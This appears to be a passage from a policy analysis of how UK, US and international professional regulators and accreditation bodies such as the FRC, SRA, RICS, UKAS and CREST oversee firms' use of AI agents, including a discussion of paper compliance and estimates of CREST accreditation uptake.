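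Firms can rely more on one of these safeguards and less on another. If a tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that a lighter review may be appropriate. It also accepts a greater risk of faulty output if the AI-enabled procedure makes an unsound audit less likely than the alternative would. This is sensible, because auditors make mistakes too. But it lets the firm decide how much checking its own agent needs, even though the firm saves money by checking less.

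Practitioners have found other gaps. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, complains that the FRC buried automation bias in a single paragraph. That's slightly unfair, since the FRC mentions the bias in several places, but the FRC never explains how a firm could tell whether its reviewers have it. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI in audit arrives as a feature of products that firms already use. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and tech, points out that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams that the FRC assumes. These firms will rely on outside suppliers but have the least power to make them answer questions.

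### An AI tool that chooses which contracts to test

The second of the FRC's two worked examples shows how the safeguards work together. An auditor checking a company's revenue usually tests a sample of its sales contracts. In the example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to pick the contracts most likely to contain a mistake.

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier sections also sells production machinery, and one contract includes three years of maintenance and a bonus if the machine reaches a target output. If the manufacturer records all the revenue on the day of delivery, it has probably recorded some of it too early, so the auditor wants that contract in the sample.

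The tool splits every contract into passages and gives each one a fixed identifier so that later steps can cite it. A language model then reads the contracts, using a prompt that specialists wrote in advance, and extracts anything on a list of possible warning signs. The tool records some signs without interpreting them, such as a mention of a bonus, a refund or a contingent payment, or a contract that runs longer than a set limit.

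Other signs need judgement, such as whether the machine and the maintenance are separate promises that the manufacturer should account for separately. The tool gathers the relevant passages and evaluates each sign with a separate prompt, using technical material that the firm has selected. The prompts instruct the model to cite the passages it relied on and to refer uncertain cases to a person.

An ordinary calculator then combines the warning signs into a risk score, using weights that the firm's audit and accounting specialists helped to set. Every contract above a certain score goes into the sample. The auditor sees which signs each sampled contract showed and tests the contract against the accounts. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected and what testing followed. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally.

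By default, nobody checks the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor reviews whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and stays alert during testing for signs that the tool has misclassified other contracts. The firm relies much more on the tests it ran before releasing the tool than it does in the FRC's other example, where a tool summarises board minutes but the auditor still reads the minutes.

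Those tests include deliberately ambiguous contracts, to check whether the model flags them for human help. This works better for uncertainty than for confident errors. If the model misreads the maintenance clause with high confidence, it won't flag the contract, which may then never reach the sample. The firm could measure such misses directly by having auditors test a few randomly chosen contracts that the tool passed over. The FRC's example doesn't include that step, although the FRC notes that its examples omit some safeguards and that a firm may perform other procedures on the same revenue.

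In the example, people also design the whole workflow, and the agent decides little more than when to ask for help. An agent that planned its own audit work would be harder to test in advance, because it might do the work differently each time. Firms are moving in that direction. In March the FRC expected agentic AI to follow the tools that firms were already adopting, and by September EY had rolled out agents across its global audit operations, as described in ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026).

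### When an auditor's AI turns up something useful

An agent can also cause problems by being useful to the client. Suppose that while reading the manufacturer's contracts, it notices that the company pays two suppliers very different prices for the same part. The finance director would like to know this, but shareholders rely on the auditor to be independent of the company's managers, and regularly giving those managers useful business advice can weaken that independence.

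On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on these independence risks, after auditors asked for help in applying its Ethical Standard. It covers auditors who share insights from AI and other technology with a company they audit, and those who give the company access to the technology to produce its own insights. The guidance is non-authoritative and adds no requirements (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). However, the Ethical Standard itself is binding and, among other things, prohibits auditors from taking part in the management decisions of a company they audit.

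The guidance lists four threats, and sharing insights about supplier prices could raise all of them. If the insights effectively steer the company's purchasing, the auditor has begun to help run the company, which is the management threat. If they affect figures that the auditor later has to check, they create a self-review threat. A self-interest threat arises if the insights look like a demonstration of technology that the company lacks, and so like a pitch for future work. Regular insights on subjects unrelated to the audit create a familiarity threat, because they can make the auditor seem too close to management.

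The FRC judges auditor independence by how the situation would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the risk to independence is greater when the work behind an insight wasn't part of the audit. Auditing standards require auditors to report serious weaknesses they find in a company's financial controls, and Wraight notes that the FRC sees no threat to independence in that. The FRC also doesn't expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight.

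This is good evidence in favour of binding duties. The independence rules existed before anyone used an agent in an audit, yet they cover a problem that a specialist in AI safety might never have identified. The FRC once added some wording on technology to the Ethical Standard itself, to match planned changes to the international ethics code, according to Linklaters' *What do the FRC’s revised Ethical Standard and new ORITP Guidance mean*. For agents, it has so far preferred to explain existing duties.

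### The United States and the international bodies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of US public companies, also relies on general standards, but it has explained less about how they apply to agents. It has no standard devoted to AI. It is researching whether auditors' growing use of technology calls for "guidance, changes to PCAOB standards, or other regulatory actions", according to the agenda quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB to seek public input on standard setting agenda for first time*. The project has no fixed timetable.

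Others have pressed the PCAOB to move faster. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of letters from auditors, investors, lawmakers and financial regulators, whose leading concerns included AI and the growing role of private equity in accounting firms. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reports that the board revised its agendas after that consultation. According to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026), the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks that AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger.

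The PCAOB's nearest equivalent to ISQM (UK) 1 is QC 1000, its new standard on a firm's system of quality control. The board amended it in September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on 2 November, and they take effect on 15 December, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* reports that the board is also shifting its inspections towards firms' quality control while still reviewing individual audits. This approach could suit the oversight of agents, because one flawed tool can affect hundreds of audits and an inspector who opens a few files might miss the pattern. It will help only if inspectors ask how the firm approved the tool.

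US auditors have recent advice from the American Institute of CPAs, which sets the rules for audits of private companies. Its practice aid has one part on companies' use of AI in their accounts and another on auditors' own use. According to the summary in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI. An auditor may soon use one agent to check figures that another agent prepared.

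The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards on which the UK's are based. On 11 November 2026 it published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools, which covers basic concepts, responsibilities and risks. The guides add no requirements. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the guide on checks before a tool's release is due in early 2027, the one on use and oversight during an audit in April or May, and the one on monitoring after release in July or August. Firms that already use agents will therefore wait months for the international guides that deal most directly with supervising them.

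The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA, has also chosen to issue guidance on new technology, in the form of a staff publication (Cohn, 2026, *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech*). It identifies seven features of technology that can make ethical decisions harder, including opacity, autonomy, scalability and speed (ICAEW, 2026, *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics*). IESBA advises accountants to look at how their tools interact, since two agents that behave well separately may not do so together.

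### Solicitors, and a law firm built on AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. Its codes of conduct require solicitors to provide a competent service, keep clients' affairs confidential, avoid misleading the court, and remain accountable for the work of people they supervise. A solicitor who files an agent's argument without reading it may breach several of these duties. Courts and tribunals have already dealt with lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented.

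The SRA also decides which firms may open. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide regulated legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims track of the courts in England and Wales, which generally handles claims of up to £10,000. Many of these debts are too small to justify a lawyer's usual fee. Garfield's system can take a client from the first letter demanding payment through to preparing for trial.

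Before authorising the firm, the SRA sought assurances on how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. It needs the client's approval before it takes any step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm carries the insurance the SRA requires. The SRA said it would monitor the firm closely.

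The ban on case law is probably the most reliable of these safeguards because it removes the dangerous function, so nobody has to catch the errors. Client approval is a more limited safeguard. A café owner can decide whether to pursue a customer for £3,000, but can't easily tell whether the system has drafted the claim properly. The solicitors have to check that, which will become harder if the firm attracts thousands of clients.

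Authorisation lets the SRA question an AI-based firm before the firm takes any clients. No body has this power over a new penetration-testing company. The power is weaker for firms the SRA has already authorised, because an established firm can add an agent to its debt-recovery department without applying again. The firm then has only the general duties to guide it.

### Surveyors' written rules

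The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than the audit and legal regulators. Its professional standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* took effect in March 2026. It binds RICS members and the firms RICS regulates worldwide when AI has a material effect on a surveying service. Its main provisions are mandatory, though some others are recommendations.

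Suppose a surveyor uses an agent to value a warehouse. The firm first has to assess the tool, partly by asking its supplier about matters such as the data behind it, and record the risks in a register. The surveyor has to understand the tool's limits and how it could be biased. When the agent suggests a value, the surveyor decides whether it is reliable enough to use and records the reasoning in writing. If the agent based its figure on sales of much newer buildings, the note should explain what the surveyor did about it.

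The firm must also tell the client in advance and in writing when it will use AI and for what purpose. Its terms of engagement explain how the client can challenge that use or seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. A client who asks can get more detail about the system and how the firm checked it.

RICS has made disclosure and written reasoning mandatory for its members, but a surveyor can leave RICS and still do much of the same work without the title. Of the three professions, surveying has the strictest rules on AI, though the law behind them is weaker than in audit.

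### Certifiers who use AI to check others

A certifier accredited by UKAS might use AI to read a factory's safety records before deciding whether the factory meets a standard. UKAS first addressed such uses in a 2025 bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. In 2026, UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, jointly published a bulletin with the same title. Both bulletins interpret existing accreditation standards and state that they add no requirements.

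Existing rules already require certifiers to tell their accreditation body about significant changes to how they work, and both bulletins count the adoption of AI as one. UKAS and DAkkS ask certifiers to describe the system, where they use it and how much they rely on it. They also do not let AI make the final decision on whether something meets a standard, because the accreditation framework reserves that decision for people.

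The other requirements vary in strictness with the use. Translating an internal email is administrative and needs little more than confidentiality, but a mistake in translating the factory's technical documents could change the certifier's conclusion. The more a certifier relies on a system for such work, the more testing and human oversight the system needs.

The earlier bulletin is more detailed. UKAS recommends an impact assessment for each AI system, tests before use and after any change that could affect earlier results, and a way for clients to complain about AI outputs. It also recommends that certifiers tell clients in advance which information they plan to use to train or run an AI system, and publish how they use AI. Nearly all of these recommendations are worded as "should", and the bulletin creates no new requirements. A certifier may struggle to tell which of them its accreditation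 standard already requires and which are only advice.

The table compares the bodies' positions at the end of 2026.

| Body | Whom it binds | Rule or guidance on AI | Who signs or answers for the work | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRC | UK statutory auditors and their firms | Guidance, on top of binding standards | The engagement partner signs; the firm answers for its quality system | The AI guidance sets no duty to disclose AI use |
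| PCAOB | Auditors of US public companies | Binding general standards; none devoted to AI | The firm signs; the engagement partner is responsible for the audit | No AI-specific duty |
| SRA | Solicitors and authorised law firms | Binding general duties, plus checks before a new firm opens | The firm and its solicitors | Enough to make informed decisions; Garfield's clients approve each step |
| RICS | Members and regulated firms | Binding standard on AI, with some recommendations | The surveyor who relies on the output | When and why the firm will use AI, in writing and in advance |
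| UKAS and DAkkS | Accredited certifiers, inspectors and laboratories | Guidance on binding accreditation standards | A competent person makes the final decision | UKAS recommends public information on AI use and advance notice about client data |

### Whether general duties say enough about agents

Critics object that duties this broad give a firm very little guidance on running an agent. A duty of competence doesn't specify how often a solicitor should check the agent's work or which actions need permission. Two firms can read the same duty differently and learn which was right only after a client has lost money. Except at RICS, most of the specific advice is also optional. Auditors must follow ISQM (UK) 1, but they can disregard nearly everything the FRC has written about agents, much as testing firms can disregard CREST's annex.

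The regulators reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would suit some uses badly. UKAS and DAkkS consider a single set of requirements for all certifiers' uses of AI "neither feasible nor appropriate". The FRC's board-minutes example gives a good reason for caution. Its hypothetical firm makes auditors read the minutes themselves, partly because it doubts whether "current models", meaning those of March 2026, could summarise them reliably enough. If the FRC had turned that judgement into a rule, it might already be making auditors do unnecessary work. The IAASB expects it may have to revise its first guide before finishing the other three.

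Supporters can also argue that a general duty covers a new kind of agent as soon as a firm starts using it, as the FRC's independence rules did, whereas CREST's specific rules are written for a human tester with an AI assistant.

The reply is convincing for technical controls, such as how to design a prompt or when to have a second model check the work, but much less so for duties to keep records and inform people. A regulator can require a firm to log what an agent did, name the person who reviewed it and tell the client, without mentioning any particular technology. RICS has made some of these duties binding, and certifiers already have to notify their accreditation body. The auditor in the FRC's contract example records the use of the tool and the contracts it selected. The FRC could require at least that much in every audit that uses an agent, and the rule would go out of date no faster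 than the duty to keep an audit file.

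## The case that accreditation produces paper compliance

A regulator can require a firm to log what its agent did and name the person who reviewed it, but the reviewer may never open the log. Sceptics expect this to be common. They think voluntary badges and compulsory duties share the weakness of rewarding firms for having the right documents.

Suppose two security firms adopt the same one-page policy on human oversight. It requires a qualified tester to supervise every agent, be able to stop it, and review its findings before the client sees them. At one firm, the tester follows the agent's commands as they run, can halt it at once, and has enough paid hours to do the job properly. The firm's records include some halted runs and many rejected findings. At the other firm, one tester supervises eight agents on eight jobs, sees a summary at the end of each day, needs a sales director's permission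 to interrupt a test, and approves everything. Both firms have a policy, a named supervisor and a signature on every report.

The first firm complies in substance, and the second only symbolically. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) defines symbolic compliance as formally adopting structures, documents or reviews that satisfy a rule without materially changing practices or risks. Sociologists have spent half a century explaining how organisations come to comply this way, often without anyone intending to deceive.

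### Keeping the policy apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have so many policies and departments that seem to have little effect on daily work because these give them legitimacy. An organisation with the structures that society considers proper looks competent, which brings it money and protects it from blame whether or not the structures improve the work. One of their examples is a company that pays for economic forecasts. Even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts, they reassure investors, and managers can point to them as evidence of prudence if the company's plans fail.

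The structures that accreditation bodies approve are general and may suit a particular job badly. A rule that a tester approves every risky step is reasonable if an agent proposes six a day, but if it proposes 200 an hour, a tester who followed the rule literally would make the agent useless. The firm can't drop the rule without losing its standing, and admitting that it ignores the rule would look even worse. So it keeps the rule on paper and lets staff find an informal way to finish the job, such as approving steps in batches.

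Meyer and Rowan call the gap between an organisation's policy and its work "decoupling". They expect decoupled organisations to avoid close inspection, because an inspector might find the gap. In their account, outsiders often cooperate, and accrediting agencies accept an organisation's credentials "ceremonially at face value".

They expected this mainly where outsiders have trouble judging results. If customers can easily evaluate what they buy, they gain some control over how the seller works. Customers can easily evaluate only part of a penetration test. The manufacturer's engineers can check whether a reported flaw exists, so a firm that never reviews its agent's findings will soon embarrass itself. But the engineers can't easily check whether the agent missed a flaw. On this theory, firms will check for false alarms fairly seriously and be much more casual about gaps in the search. CREST's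 six areas don't directly address those gaps.

### How a policy comes to count as compliance

Making the duty compulsory may not help. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by employers without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, and many created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. They could do all this without changing whom they promoted. Courts then began to treat such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, which meant employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

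In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) attributes this pattern to ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. All three conditions are present in AI oversight. A solicitor's duty of competence and CREST's phrase "suitably competent personnel" are both vague about agents. None of the rules described so far requires a firm to publish how often its agents miss something. Compliance staff and consultants will interpret "oversight" for firms, usually as a policy, a committee and a training course.

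If the manufacturer sues the second firm over a flaw that its agent missed, the firm's lawyers will produce the oversight policy and the accreditation certificate. If the judge accepts them without asking whether the supervisor could have stopped the agent, other firms will learn that a policy is enough. This argument counts against binding duties at least as much as against voluntary accreditation, because courts decide what a legal duty means.

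A version of this has already happened with software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. US forensic laboratories must test the software themselves before using it on real cases, and a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences has issued a standard for those tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied five laboratories' published test reports and found that all five could pass as compliant yet fell short of the standard's aims. For instance, the standard was meant to make laboratories restrict their use of the software where it had failed in testing, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The standard's wording allowed this because it often required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a matter, which they could do with little or no testing.

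In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. In two other federal cases that Jin and colleagues describe, judges looked beyond compliance and excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. The study covers only five reports, and the researchers read documents without watching anyone work, but it offers the closest parallel to the rules for AI agents because a professional body wrote the standard and firms test the software themselves. CREST's principles leave firms similar discretion by using terms such as "relevant" and "where appropriate".

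### Checking the records of the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power examined how inspection changed as medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits spread through Britain and North America from the early 1980s. An inspector who visits a hospital for a few days can't watch most of its treatment, so they check the hospital's own system for controlling quality. The hospital then has a reason to produce records that are easy to check. Over time, inspection shifts from the work to the paperwork about it.

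Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. The records may have little connection with what people do, as in Meyer and Rowan's theory. Or people may change their work to produce better records, which can be worse. For example, if an assessor wants proof that testers review every finding, the firm's software may make them click "approve" and type a reason. A tester who spends the afternoon typing 80 reasons has less time to notice that the agent never tried the backup server. Language models have also made such records much easier to produce. A firm can have one write 80 different, thoughtful-sounding review notes in a minute, so a well-written note is now poor evidence that anybody thought about the finding.

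Certificates for AI management systems show how far inspection can be from the work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate confirms that the organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't confirm that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical machines, and proposes adding a separate technical assessment to the audit.

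The standard isn't misleading about what it certifies, and certifying a process makes sense because an agent may change every month. A certificate for the March version would be useless by summer. The problem arises when a security firm puts the certificate on its website and a client takes it as proof that the firm's agent will stay within scope.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) revisits three weaknesses that critics found in his theory. The argument relied heavily on Britain, it tended to pick cases where the effect had already appeared, and it didn't explain what kept the process going. The second criticism also applies to much of the sceptics' case, because people write books about hollow inspections more often than about inspections that worked.

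### When the badge attracts the wrong firms

Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at buyers. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one. They will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average gets worse. A quality badge can prevent this process, called adverse selection, but only if bad sellers find the badge too expensive to get.

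Suppose a careful security firm would earn an extra £15,000 a year from a badge for supervising its AI agents properly. A careless firm would earn an extra £30,000, because it has fewer satisfied clients to recommend it and so gains more from an official endorsement. Whether each firm seeks the badge depends on what the badge costs it.

If the assessor picks several past jobs and asks for their full records, the careful firm spends £10,000 collecting records it already keeps. The careless firm would have to hire reviewers and slow its agents down, at a cost of £50,000. Only the careful firm joins, so buyers can rely on the badge.

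Now suppose the assessor reads only written policies. The careful firm still spends £10,000, because it carefully describes what it really does. The careless firm edits a template for £5,000. Both join. After a few years, buyers notice that firms with the badge do no better work than firms without it, and the badge loses half its value. The careful firm now gains less than it spends and leaves, while the careless firm still makes a profit.

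| What the assessor checks | Careful firm's gain and cost | Careless firm's gain and cost | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of jobs the assessor picks | £15,000 and £10,000 | £30,000 and £50,000 | Only the careful firm |
| Written policies | £15,000 and £10,000 | £30,000 and £5,000 | Both |
| Written policies, after buyers lose trust | £7,500 and £10,000 | £15,000 and £5,000 | Only the careless firm |

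The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two firms' costs is what matters. Longer forms can make things worse, because they take up more of the careful firm's time while the careless firm buys a longer template. A requirement is useful if a firm can meet it cheaply only when it already supervises its agents. CREST mostly reviews documents, so it is closer to the second row, but it also checks that a firm has enough competent staff, which is harder to fake than a policy.

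Outsiders seem to reward claims about AI that they can't check. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) cites Liu and Li's finding that firms making symbolic claims about their AI got bank loans more easily. Those claims were about using AI rather than supervising it, but a bank that can't judge them is in much the same position as the manufacturer.

Accreditation can also lead firms that already have it to do only the minimum. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that has to meet a visible standard to win a customer. The vendor does no more than the standard requires, since extra openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Its spending on preventing harm then depends on how likely somebody is to produce evidence against it. If switching suppliers is expensive, the customer monitors the vendor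 less, because it can do little with what it learns.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is expensive and nobody audits independently, and to 27% when switching is cheaper. With a strong independent audit as well, it falls to zero. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the example shows the direction of each effect but is a poor guide to its size. Switching is less of a problem in security testing, because a client can change penetration testers between tests. The result on independent evidence applies more directly to security testing.

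### Rules that keep competitors out

Some sceptics suspect that professions write rules partly to protect their own income. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it limits competition. Meyer and Rowan similarly noticed that powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, and that rivals then have to compete on those terms.

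The requirement that a qualified tester confirm every finding protects clients from false alarms, but it also guarantees work for qualified testers, and practitioners run much of CREST. The exclusion of fully autonomous attacks could keep a dangerous product off clients' networks, or it could hold back a start-up whose agent can do a team's two weeks of work in one night. Both motives may be present, and a rule can be good for clients even if the people who wrote it profit from it.

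One way to tell whether an accreditation body cares mainly about quality is to ask what would persuade it to change the rule. Suppose a start-up shows in blind trials that its agent, with one supervisor for every five jobs, misses fewer flaws and causes fewer accidents than an ordinary team. A body that cares mainly about quality would consider accepting this arrangement. If the body still insisted on one tester per job, it would need to explain what clients gain by paying for that.

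The charge that accreditation keeps firms out is hard to reconcile with the complaint that badges are too easy to get, because a rule that anyone can satisfy with a template excludes nobody. Both can be true if compliance costs some firms more than others. An established firm may already employ qualified testers and a compliance officer, while a start-up has to hire them, even if neither firm's reviewers look closely at the agent's work. The charge is stronger for solicitors, who have a legal monopoly on some work, than for CREST.

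### How a paper policy can become real

Defenders of accreditation can accept much of this and still think that paper compliance is a useful start. Suppose the second firm appoints a head of AI oversight only because an assessor expects one. That person has a professional reputation to protect and a reason to ask for a budget. If a bank asks to see the log of the last test, the firm has to start keeping one. A junior tester who refuses to approve an exploit can point to the policy, which is easier than telling a manager that the exploit feels unsafe.

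The sceptics' own sources partly support this reply. Meyer and Rowan write that people who commit themselves to an organisation's official picture also commit to "making things work out backstage". They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concludes that auditing doesn't inherently undermine the values of the work and may add to them.

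Some evidence also comes from companies that build AI. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry try to develop AI responsibly. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts did most of this work with little support. Some companies in regulated fields formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the staff or expertise to do it. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated roles and established testing procedures, and a few found that good documentation had become part of how companies judged their employees' performance. Many companies started to build these structures before regulation could be enforced, because they expected it.

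That is encouraging, but most of the studies relied on interviews and surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. People reported more organised work, but a sceptic would expect the same reports from a company that had become better at looking organised. Few of the studies dealt specifically with generative AI. Deng and colleagues themselves think that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in the field.

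Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further, arguing that extra committees and policies can leave an organisation with less control over its AI because they spread authority among so many people that nobody can act quickly. Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it, but the paper's examples, such as advisory committees with no veto, suggest a practical way to judge the defenders' reply. The second firm's head of AI oversight is likely to make a difference if they can stop a profitable job, and much less likely to if they can only write to the sales director.

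### Five questions that divide the three positions

The three positions predict different things about how firms will behave:

- Reach: how much of firms' work with agents do the rules cover? Supporters of voluntary accreditation expect buyers to draw most firms in. Supporters of binding duties expect the careless ones to stay out.
- Visibility: can a reviewer or assessor tell what an agent did and what it missed? If they can't, even an honest firm may be unable to show that it followed the rules.
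- Punishment: does a firm that breaks the rules lose anything it cares about? Even the threat of expulsion achieves little if the body seldom uses it.
- Effect on conduct: do firms work differently after they join a scheme or come under a duty? Sceptics expect new policies and little else, while defenders expect the policies to change the work over time.
- Independence: who chooses and pays the inspector? An inspector who depends on the firm for income has a reason to accept its paperwork, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists auditor independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest among the conditions that AI audits still lack.

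## How much AI use the schemes reach

An accreditation scheme can govern a firm's AI agents only if the firm joins it. By late July 2026, more than 100 organisations had signed CREST's AI Charter, which requires little of them. CREST's accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing is considerably more demanding, and ten firms had gained it by early September.

### From signature to accreditation

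CREST announced the Charter on 12 June with about 60 founding signatories, according to Simpson. Computer Weekly's *Cyber body Crest launches AI security charter* also put the founding group at 60, but Poireault reported 73 on 9 July. Infosecurity Magazine reported more than 100 signatories on 28 July, some of which may be community signatories that don't sell security testing.

| Date in 2026 | Organisations | What they had done |
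|---|---|---|
| 12 June | About 60 | Signed the Charter |
| 9 July | 73 | Signed the Charter |
| 28 July | Over 100 | Signed the Charter |
| 28 July | Over 50 | Started accreditation for their use of AI |
| 3 September | 10 | Gained accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing |
| 11 November | 4 | Gained accreditation in Security Testing of AI |

Simpson's count of members that had started accrediting or demonstrating their responsible use of AI might include firms that had only sent in a form. If the ten firms accredited by September came from this group, about one in five had finished within five weeks. Others have probably qualified since.

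The four firms in the last row don't count toward the ten because, as Salivio explains, they qualified to test clients' AI systems. That scheme, Security Testing of AI, has also grown more slowly, with four firms after 11 weeks. Applicants must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, SecurityBrief US reports, so both schemes recruit from much the same firms. Probably fewer of those firms know how to attack an AI system than how to use one.

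### How many members CREST has

These counts are hard to turn into shares because sources give different figures for CREST's total membership. Poireault reported that the 73 signatories represented 10% of CREST's members, which implies about 730. CREST's website gives a figure of over 500 accredited members, which SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026) repeats.

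The lower figure is much more likely to be right. CREST's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists members by region, and the regions add up to 423. Membership grew by about 20% that year. At the same pace, CREST would have had around 560 members by the middle of 2026. Reaching 730 would have required growth of more than 70% in 18 months. The June announcement also described about 60 signatories as "more than ten per cent" of members, which can be true only if CREST has fewer than about 600. Poireault's 10% probably repeats this phrase without the "more than".

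### A rough estimate of coverage

Jones reports that 69% of the 62 security providers in CREST's survey used AI in penetration testing. If the same is true of 500 members, 345 of them use it. The ten accredited firms would then be 2.9% of the AI users, and the 50 that had started the process would be 14.5%. The table repeats the calculation with 730 members, in case the higher figure is right.

| Assumed members | Members using AI in tests | Share accredited (10 firms) | Share that had started (50 firms) |
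|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 345 | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| 730 | 504 | 2.0% | 9.9% |

The 69% comes from a small sample of firms that chose to answer, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The result doesn't depend much on that figure, though. Even if the sample of 62 were random, the true share could lie anywhere between 57% and 81%. Ten firms would then be 3.5% of the AI users among 500 members at the low end of that range, and 2.5% at the high end.

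The estimate is more sensitive to how many members sell penetration tests. CREST also accredits firms for incident response, threat intelligence and running security operations centres, and some of those firms don't sell penetration tests. If only half of the 500 members did, the ten firms would make up 5.8% of the AI users. Counting firms also gives a consultancy with 300 testers the same weight as one with three. The share of tests that accredited firms carry out would be a better measure, and it could be much higher or lower than the share of firms.

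The estimate's biggest weakness is its early date. CREST had been taking applications for only five weeks when it announced the first ten firms, so even a scheme that would eventually cover nearly every firm would have looked small. The figure is useful mainly as a baseline. If the 50 firms that had started by July all qualify and few others follow, that would weaken the case for voluntary accreditation.

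Domain 7, which contains CREST's general rules on AI use, could reach firms much faster than the optional annex. CREST will probably apply it to every accredited firm at the next annual renewal, so it could cover all 500 or so by late 2027. However, its rules are less specific about agents than the annex's.

### Using AI and using agents

The 69% includes firms that use a chatbot to tidy up their reports. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, which summarises the same survey, breaks the figure down by task. In the survey, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning networks and listing what is on them, but only 9% used autonomous, agent-based testing.

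Nine per cent of 500 members would be 45 firms. Ten accredited firms would equal 22% of that number, far more than 2.9%. But the ten may not all be among the 45, since a firm can seek accreditation while using AI for modest tasks. Packetlabs, for example, tests mostly by hand. It's quite possible that most of the firms running agents on clients' networks have yet to apply.

The 9% figure is also out of date. CREST had the findings by February 2026, and agents have improved so much since then that more firms probably use them now.

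CREST surveyed organisations it had accredited, so a government survey provides an outside check. For *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 200 companies that help clients secure their software. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 39% of them used no AI or machine learning to deliver their services. The most common use was in testing applications for flaws, at 30%.

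At most 61% of the companies in the government's survey were therefore using AI, even though the question covered all their services and included older kinds of machine learning. CREST's members may use AI more than the rest of the industry, perhaps because they are bigger. About half of the companies in the government's survey had fewer than ten staff. The surveys differ too much for the eight-point gap to be conclusive, but applying the 69% to firms outside CREST would probably overstate their use of AI.

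### How quickly other schemes grew

The uptake of an older security standard gives some idea of what to expect. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, came out in October 2005. ISO's annual survey counted 5,797 certificates at the end of 2006 and 71,549 at the end of 2022. This twelvefold growth took 16 years, even though the standard had a head start because many early holders already had certificates for the British standard it grew out of. Organisations of any kind can seek the certificate, and these totals don't show what share of them hold one.

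The UK government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures, in June 2014. Within months it required the certificate from suppliers bidding for certain government contracts, such as those that involve handling personal information. A decade later, only a few per cent of British businesses in the government's annual survey of security breaches said they held it. Most businesses never bid for those contracts and so have little reason to get the certificate. Every company in the NCSC's CHECK scheme holds the more demanding version, Cyber Essentials Plus, because the scheme requires it.

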